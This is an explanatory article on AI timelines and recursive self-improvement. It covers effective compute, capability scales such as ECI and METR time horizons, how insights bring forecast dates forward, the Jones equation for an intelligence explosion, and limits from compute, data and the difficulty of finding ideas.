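# How new insights speed up AI development, and why they are hard to separate from AI timelines

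## What an AI timeline is and what counts as an insight

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates, with perhaps a 10% chance by one year, a 50% chance by a later one, and some probability spread over the following decades. The date depends partly on how much computing power AI companies can buy and partly on what their researchers discover. These discoveries, or insights, bring the date forward because a better method gets more ability out of the same hardware. Their effect is hard to estimate separately because AI systems now help to find them, and how much they help depends on how capable they already are.

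### Dates and milestones

A timeline means little unless it specifies the milestone being forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also differed a great deal depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

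More recent forecasts tend to use milestones tied to particular kinds of work, including several from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the group's Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) applies much the same test to research staff, in that the company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but they put only a 35–65% chance on Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The same people made both forecasts from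 the same evidence. The SAR forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

A milestone can also refer to either what AI could do or what people use it for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls AI research "automatable" once AI can improve technology at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers for years after that because of regulation or slow adoption.

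### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Compute is computing power. AI companies use it to train models, run experiments and run finished models for users. Timeline forecasts usually start with training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making one model.

How much capability a given amount of training compute produces depends on the method. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers learn to reach that level with half the compute, *A* doubles. Their simple example uses the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

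A compute multiplier applies the same idea to one insight. It is the factor by which the insight cuts the compute needed for a given result, so a method that needs a third of the compute has a multiplier of 3. The multipliers of independent improvements compound, so twelve gains of 10% each together give a multiplier of about 3.1.

Effective compute puts hardware and method into one number:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

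If a company trains a model with four times as much compute as last year and a recipe three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old recipe on twelve times last year's compute.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both growth rates. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. A common estimate for algorithmic efficiency is a factor of about 3 a year, but others range from 1.5 to 10, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. Multiplying the central figures gives growth in effective compute by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, and multiplying the extremes gives a range of 6 to 50.

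The identity assumes that an insight has the same multiplier at every scale. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report has efficiency growing by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If that is right, a researcher who measures an insight's multiplier on a small test model will get the wrong value for a much larger one.

### Two scales for capability

All of this talk of "a given level of capability" requires some way to measure capability. Two scales dominate the evidence.

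The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, computes it from scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. It estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so that good results on hard benchmarks count for more. Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score means nothing by itself. But the scale is linear, and a steeper rise in ECI indicates faster progress. Developers can inflate a score by tuning their models to the benchmarks.

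Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. According to online notes headed *Epoch AI*, it uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results link these benchmarks to the public data.

ECI scores can be roughly converted to effective compute and back. Under the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, tripling effective compute adds about 7 ECI points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15.

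The second scale is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. A model that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes several times faster than a person would.

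The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more and longer tasks, reproduced that figure for the whole period but found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though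 both are tenfold increases.

METR's established tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, so a horizon's implications for ordinary work are less clear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this problem. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

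### What counts as an insight

An insight is a new idea or method that gives more AI capability from the same resources. In the terms above, it raises *A*. Buying more chips raises training compute but doesn't change *A*. For example, a company that reruns last year's training recipe with ten times the compute will get a better model without a new insight.

Most insights are small. Engineers find a better schedule for adjusting the model during training, a cleaner way to filter the training text, or a way to write chip-level code that wastes less of the hardware. Some of these improvements have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chip-level code running at 50% efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two.

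The transformer is the standard example of a large insight. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and most large language models have used some form of it since. Earlier language models processed a passage one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once and relates each word directly to the others, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

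Reinforcement learning for reasoning is more recent. Developers give a model problems, let it work through them at length, and reward the attempts that reach a correct answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, brought the approach to wide attention. The approach works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. One insight may therefore have a large multiplier for some abilities and a small one for others, so its effect on a timeline will depend on the milestone.

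Insight and compute are sometimes hard to separate. Reasoning models use extra compute every time they answer a question, but *A* as defined above counts only training compute. A method that moves compute from training to use therefore looks more efficient than it is. Another problem arises when a method reaches a capability the old approach could not have reached at any affordable scale, because nobody can run the comparison needed to calculate its multiplier.

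### How far one insight moves the date

The simplest case treats the milestone as a fixed amount of effective compute. Call today's amount *E*, the amount the milestone needs *M*, and the factor by which effective compute grows each year *G*. The wait in years is then

log(*M*/*E*) / log *G*

Suppose researchers now find an insight with a compute multiplier of *m*. Effective compute jumps from *E* to *mE*, and growth carries on at the old rate. The remaining distance shrinks by log *m*, so the date comes forward by

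log *m* / log *G* years

With *G* = 10 and *m* = 3, this is about 0.48 years, or nearly six months. The table gives the shift in months for other values. The growth rates of 6 and 50 are the extremes mentioned earlier, and 15 is the top of the central range.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (*G*) | *m* = 1.1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 12.0 |
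| 15 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 7.1 |

*M* no longer appears in the formula, so two forecasters who disagree by decades about how far off a milestone is can still agree on how many months a particular insight saves, as long as they agree on *G* and *m*.

The formula also implies that an insight saves less time when progress is already fast, because ordinary growth would soon have produced the same gain. If training compute stopped growing and better algorithms alone tripled effective compute each year, an insight with a multiplier of 3 would save one year.

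*G* already includes the normal flow of new methods, because growth in algorithmic efficiency is part of growth in effective compute. A threefold gain that arrives on schedule as part of that flow does not move the date. To avoid double counting, *m* must represent only the gain beyond what the forecaster had already built into the trend.

### Insights that change the rate of progress

The insight described so far advances progress once without changing its speed. An insight can also change *G*, for instance by making AI systems more useful to researchers looking for the next improvement.

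The arithmetic is then different. At *G* = 10, a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute is three years away. If an insight doubles *G* to 20, the wait falls to about 2.3 years, which saves roughly eight months. For a milestone that needs a million times today's effective compute, the same insight cuts the wait from six years to about 4.6 and saves nearly seventeen months. Because *M* no longer drops out, a forecaster can't say how much time the insight saves without already having a view of how far away the milestone is, and that view is most of what a timeline consists of.

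Epoch AI has looked for both effects in the record of AI capabilities. One of the curves it fitted assumes a constant rate of progress. Another gives reasoning models a separate trend line, which can be higher than the line for other models, steeper, or both. A higher line would fit a one-off gain, and a steeper line would fit a change in the rate. The two can look much alike soon after an insight, when there are only a few new models to plot.

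One insight may both raise AI capability and speed up later progress. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability, and capability speeds up improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Even a modest training trick could then speed up algorithmic progress a little, by an amount that depends on how much AI contributes to research at the time. The open question is whether anyone can estimate the contribution of insights separately from the date they help determine.

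## How better methods speed up the search for better methods

The classic argument that AI could speed up its own development comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

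The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if the machine designs a better one, the next improvement may take longer than the last because it is harder to find. The machines would then keep getting better, but more and more slowly, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much each improvement adds to research, compared with how much harder it makes the next one to find.

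Good also required more of AI than he needed to, because AI can help improve AI long before it outdoes everyone at everything. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives two early examples, both involving systems that were far from ultraintelligent. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 they used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, which is the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time.

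### Once round the loop

Suppose a company's researchers find a training method that doubles algorithmic efficiency, *A*. The company can now train a more capable model on the chips it already owns, and that model can take over research tasks that only people could do before. Other methods reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, so the company can run more copies on the same chips and use them to do more of the tasks that AI already handles. Either way, the company gets more research done, which leads to further insights, and the loop starts again.

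The AI part of the research staff could become very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size from the amount of text that models generate, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million full-time researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes AI that works at expert level and costs no more to run than today's models.

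Such a workforce would also grow without new chips. The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. Chan and colleagues calculate that if efficiency keeps improving at the present pace, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

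However, more copies of an AI are a poor substitute for a better one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the usual economic model adds researchers together as if they differed only in speed. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If AI only becomes more capable, the company has to spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks. In this model, AI can keep accelerating AI research only if it becomes both cheaper and more capable fast enough, and extra progress on one cannot make up for too little on the other.

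### The Jones equation

Most formal treatments of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency is rising at a given moment. *E* here stands for research effort, not effective compute as before. Chan and colleagues count only human and AI labour as research effort, not the compute used in experiments.

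The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort produces only about 1.4 times the progress, because people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

The exponent β (beta) determines how past discoveries affect new ones. If β is 0, a fixed research staff raises *A* by the same percentage every month. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of the growing total. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find or, in Ord's term, that earlier researchers have fished out the pond. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance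 between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, so nobody can make either discovery again.

The growth rate of *A* is dA/dt divided by *A*, and it determines how long *A* takes to double. With a fixed staff and a positive β, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, so keeping it steady requires more and more research effort. In Jones's account of economic history, a growing population supplied that effort. Technology allowed the population to grow, and the larger population produced more technology.

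### When AI supplies the research effort

AI can take the place of population growth in this story. Suppose that AI does all the research and that compute stays fixed. Chan and colleagues then set research effort proportional to algorithmic efficiency:

E = kA

where *k* is a constant. The step is easy to justify if *A* measures how cheaply a model runs, since doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *A* measures training efficiency, as it does in the formula for effective compute, doubling it produces more capable researchers and leaves their number unchanged. One then has to assume that the gain in ability is worth as much as a doubling of headcount, and Chan and colleagues themselves call this assumption potentially questionable.

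Putting kA in place of *E* gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, *r*, so the growth rate rises only if *r* exceeds 1.

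Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of another team's central estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, research effort must rise by about 65% with each doubling of *A* for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. Under full automation, effort doubles whenever *A* does, more than the required 65%, so progress speeds up.

A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, which is strange if one takes the stepping-on-toes effect seriously. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to 1 or less. Halving both exponents would leave *r* at about 1.4, and the loop would still accelerate, but more gently, because how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, not their ratio.

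### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a more general condition is useful. Cunningham and colleagues state one in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in an input causes, with the other inputs held fixed. In their baseline model, a rise in *A* affects the rate of new improvements by two routes:

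- The self-feedback loop runs directly from *A* to dA/dt. Existing methods may make new ones easier to find, or they may have used up the easy ones.
- The core feedback loop runs from *A* to AI capability, and from capability to dA/dt.

The strength of the core loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency gives 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.8% faster improvement, the core loop has a strength of 0.4. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or compute, requires

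self-feedback loop + core feedback loop > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is dA/dt divided by *A*. If a 1% rise in *A* raises dA/dt by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays the same, so it increases only when dA/dt rises by more than 1%.

The Jones equation with full automation is a special case in which the self-feedback loop has strength 1 − β and the core loop has strength λ, so their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. With the values above, self-feedback is −0.01 and the core loop is 1.40, which add up to 1.39, so nearly all the acceleration comes from AI doing research. With the same exponents, a fixed human staff would take about twice as long for each doubling as for the one before.

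The total determines which of three regimes applies. In the table, β is fixed at 1.01, λ varies, and the first doubling in each row takes 4.5 months.

| λ | Total elasticity | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 116% | 78 months |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 40.5 months |
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |

AI does all the research in every row, including the one where progress slows down, so full automation is not enough for acceleration. Progress may well jump when AI researchers first take over, because there are many more researchers. But Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if the loop is weak, progress then slows from that higher speed. An outside observer could easily mistake the jump for the start of an explosion.

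Full automation isn't strictly necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, however good AI becomes, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if that share shrinks fast enough. The pace of automation matters more in this model than when the last human researcher stops being useful.

The condition also concerns only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI could become very good at optimising training code, and so speed up algorithmic progress, without becoming much better at jobs for which developers lack suitable training data. A forecaster predicting when there will be an automated AI researcher can use the condition almost unchanged, but one predicting when AI will outperform experts at nearly everything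 also has to know how much gains in *A* improve performance in other work.

### Nine doublings in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They start with a doubling of *A* that takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace from software improvements alone. With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next one takes 76% as long. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about half a month.

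Adding up all nine gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At a constant pace they would take 40.5 months. By the end, *A* has risen 512-fold and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues call roughly this an "intelligence explosion", an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

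All the times in the calculation scale with the length of the first doubling. A doubling time of 4.5 months means *A* grows by a factor of more than 6 a year, about twice the common estimate of 3. If *A* triples each year, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months and all nine take about 29. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months but both exponents are halved, the total rises from 17 months to about 25. On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's pace, even though a workforce of millions would presumably speed up research as soon as it arrived. It also leaves out possible shortages of compute and data.

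If the series continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, after which *A* would be infinite. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described the same pattern in 1985 using computer speed. If AI researchers kept chips improving, and each doubling of speed halved the time to the next, the doublings might take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, never totaling more than four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach infinity. The equation may be accurate for a long stretch and then fail, much as exponential growth describes bacteria only until they run out of food.

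### Insights that raise the level and insights that raise the rate

The same numbers help explain why the kind of insight matters. The comparison below uses Chan and colleagues' equation, but it is only an illustration, and they don't make it themselves. It assumes that AI does all the research, that λ and β stay at 1.40 and 1.01, and that nothing else limits the pace. The milestone is a 512-fold rise in *A*. The comparison also assumes that each insight comes as a surprise, requires no resources and takes full effect at once.

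Suppose one insight, perhaps a better way of filtering training data, doubles *A* once. Because the growth rate depends only on *A*, research continues as it would have after an ordinary doubling. The company saves the time that doubling would have taken, which is 4.5 months at the start and about half a month at the ninth doubling.

Another insight doubles research productivity, so the same researchers at the same level of *A* make twice as much progress each month. A reliable way to predict from small experiments which methods will work in a large model might do this. Every remaining doubling takes half as long. At the start, this cuts 17.2 months to 8.6.

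| Insight arrives at the start of | Months left without it | Months saved by doubling *A* | Months saved by doubling research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 17.2 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 3rd doubling | 9.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 5th doubling | 4.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 7th doubling | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Raising the rate halves the remaining time, which saves more time than raising the level does while at least three doublings remain. Near the end, little time is left to halve, so raising the level saves more.

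An insight of the first kind that doubles *A* at the start brings every later level forward by the same 4.5 months, just as it would if progress never accelerated. The loop, in which a higher *A* means more research effort and so raises *A* further, doesn't lengthen that lead, but it does make the gap in capability widen over time. With the insight, *A* reaches 512 times its starting value after about 12.7 months, by which time it would have risen only about 17-fold without it. A rival that missed the insight would stay 4.5 months behind, but those months would come to represent a much larger difference in what its AI could do.

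The loop also means that to estimate how much time a future insight will save, a forecaster must first estimate how capable AI will be when the insight arrives. With steady growth, an insight saves the same amount of time whenever it arrives, but here a doubling of *A* can save 4.5 months or two weeks, depending on how far the acceleration has already gone.

### Slower loops through revenue, data and chips

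The discussion so far has treated compute as fixed, but better AI also helps companies get more of it. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to train the next model, run experiments and run AI researchers. Wider use and faster economic growth also generate more training data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such loops already operate within individual companies, even if AI has had little effect on the economy as a whole. For now, investors provide most of the money, so spending on chips depends largely on what they expect future models to earn.

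These economic loops can make software progress accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. The extended condition of Cunningham and colleagues divides the strength of the core loop by one minus the strength of self-feedback. In the fully automated Jones model, the result is λ/β, or *r*. The condition then adds the contributions of the economic loops, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. With an *r* of 0.8, software progress would gradually slow down on its own. If the economic loops contributed another 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

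*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general version, in which research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The infinity shouldn't be taken literally, but the result suggests that a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter when software research is already fully automated.

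Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two further loops in hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

Improving AI through better chips or new factories takes longer than improving it through software. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Even if AI took over chip design and software research on the same day, software could go through eight three-month training cycles in the two years a company spent building a factory.

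The software loop will probably also be automated first. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff do it. Chip designers, by contrast, pass on much of their specialised knowledge from person to person, often at companies that don't develop AI, and they have to test some ideas in physical experiments. Automating chip production also requires capable robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

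Yet a slower loop can be more likely to sustain itself. Forethought very roughly estimates a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate on its own, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Once robots can build robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so production depends less on finding ever harder ideas. Hardware could therefore accelerate AI progress years after an acceleration from software alone had faded.

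Ord calls the time needed to go once round a loop its generation time. It ranges from decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for a better way to train a model, to seconds for a change to the software around a finished model. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they are likely to run out of improvements quickly. The Jones equation has no generation time, because every gain in *A* immediately adds to research effort. In the 17-month calculation, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than the three months needed to train a new model. Progress could keep to that schedule only if training became much faster or if most of the gains came from improving existing models.

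## What slows the loop, and how strong it is on current estimates

In the 17-month calculation, AI researchers are held back only by ideas getting harder to find. In practice, they would also need compute for experiments and training data. They would have to wait for training runs to finish, and people would have to do any tasks AI couldn't. The companies that could measure these constraints publish few of the figures, so most estimates of how much they slow progress rely on rough proxies.

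### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors documented this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken substantially more research labour over time.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI research probably follows the same pattern but argues that automation could more than make up for it. A human researcher takes years to train, whereas a company can quickly move more compute to an AI workforce. Research could then speed up even as it gets harder, which happens after full automation if the return to research, *r*, is above 1.

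### Estimates of the return to research

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used data on the growth of research input and software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured input by counting published papers. For efficiency they had only one average growth rate per field, so they assumed constant progress. They worked out which values of *r* fitted the data, starting from deliberately weak assumptions.

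The central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning run from 1.2 to 1.9. Values above 1 would mean acceleration, but only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below 1, so the data in those fields also fit a loop that fades out. Computer chess has better records of progress, because chess programs have had ratings for decades, and Tadepalli cites a central estimate of only 0.83 for it.

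Counting publications is a weak way to measure research labour because fields borrow from each other. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the people who developed this idea, while a broader count would include many vision researchers whose work never helped a language model. Chan and colleagues describe the publication count as a count of unique authors, and Ho and Whitfill describe it as a count of papers, but the problem is much the same.

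Leaving some researchers out of the count doesn't necessarily bias *r*, because the estimate depends on how fast research input grows, not on its size. If a count misses half the researchers every year, its growth rate is still right. But *r* will be biased if the missing half grows at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. An estimate based on companies alone would then overstate the growth in input and make *r* too low. But academic ideas may matter less if many of them fail at the scale of leading models.

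### Labour alone, or labour and compute together

Authors also mean different things by *r*. Some mean the all-input return, which is the return when staff and compute grow together. Others mean the labour-only return, which is the return when the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed, as in a software loop. The labour-only return is lower because doubling the researchers achieves less than doubling both researchers and compute.

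Ho and Whitfill's other method shows how large the gap could be. At OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in the field roughly tripled. Compute made up about two-thirds of the research budget and labour one-third. Weighting the growth rates by these shares gives an all-input return of about 0.96. If compute and labour combine in the simplest standard way, the labour-only return is this figure multiplied by labour's share, or about 0.32. The same adjustment cuts the paper-based estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

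Chan and colleagues define *r* as labour-only but use the range of 1.2 to 1.9 without this reduction, and treat compute as a separate brake. That is reasonable only if compute doesn't matter much. Otherwise, the range is too high. If a count of papers measures research effort as a whole, the reduction applies, and if it measures only people, it leaves out the growth in compute that helped them. Compute was also growing over the period, which makes it hard to tell software gains from gains that depended on that growth and probably inflates the estimate of *r* further.

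| Estimate | Research input counted | Central *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and compute | 0.96 | none given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute | 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

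Tadepalli's estimate differs from the others in the table in its output as well as its input. The others mostly use the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. His main source is therefore the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. He pools this with three estimates from training, then divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff, deliberately leaving experiment compute out of the model. Even so, his result of 1.07 is barely enough for acceleration.

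### Compute for experiments

Most new methods need testing, and tests use compute. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most researchers might have to wait to run experiments. But they might also get more out of the same chips by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and whichever is scarcer eventually limits progress.

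In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When one input gets cheaper, a company that wants to keep its costs down will shift towards it, and the size of the shift indicates how easily that input replaces the other. They compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

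This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute as the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

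The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it was replacing labour. But their largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured in such experiments, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because labour couldn't replace it.

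The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run by the same factor. Software progress could then explode only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If small experiments are enough, doubling algorithmic efficiency could let the same chips run twice as many experiments.

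Evidence supports both views. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones. But the transformer's advantage is large at high training compute and fairly small at low compute, so a researcher who tested it only on small models might have missed most of its value.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the matter. Based on a single report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate built on it could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later analysis in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The finding of easy substitution isn't secure either. When Whitfill and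 Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, even though σ went from above 1 to below it.

Even if compute and labour are complements, progress could speed up a great deal before compute stopped the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. The standard formula gives a limit of roughly 30 times if compute and labour start with equal weight, but less than 8 times if compute starts with the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill estimate.

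### Data

More capable models also need suitable training data. Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028 new internet text will probably appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace. Human demonstrations will also be less useful once AI outperforms the people giving them.

In mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning partly avoids the shortage of data because models learn from their own attempts. AI research has some of the same advantages, since an AI can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. This is harder in biology, where feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments. A shortage of data may therefore slow progress towards broad expertise more than it slows the software loop.

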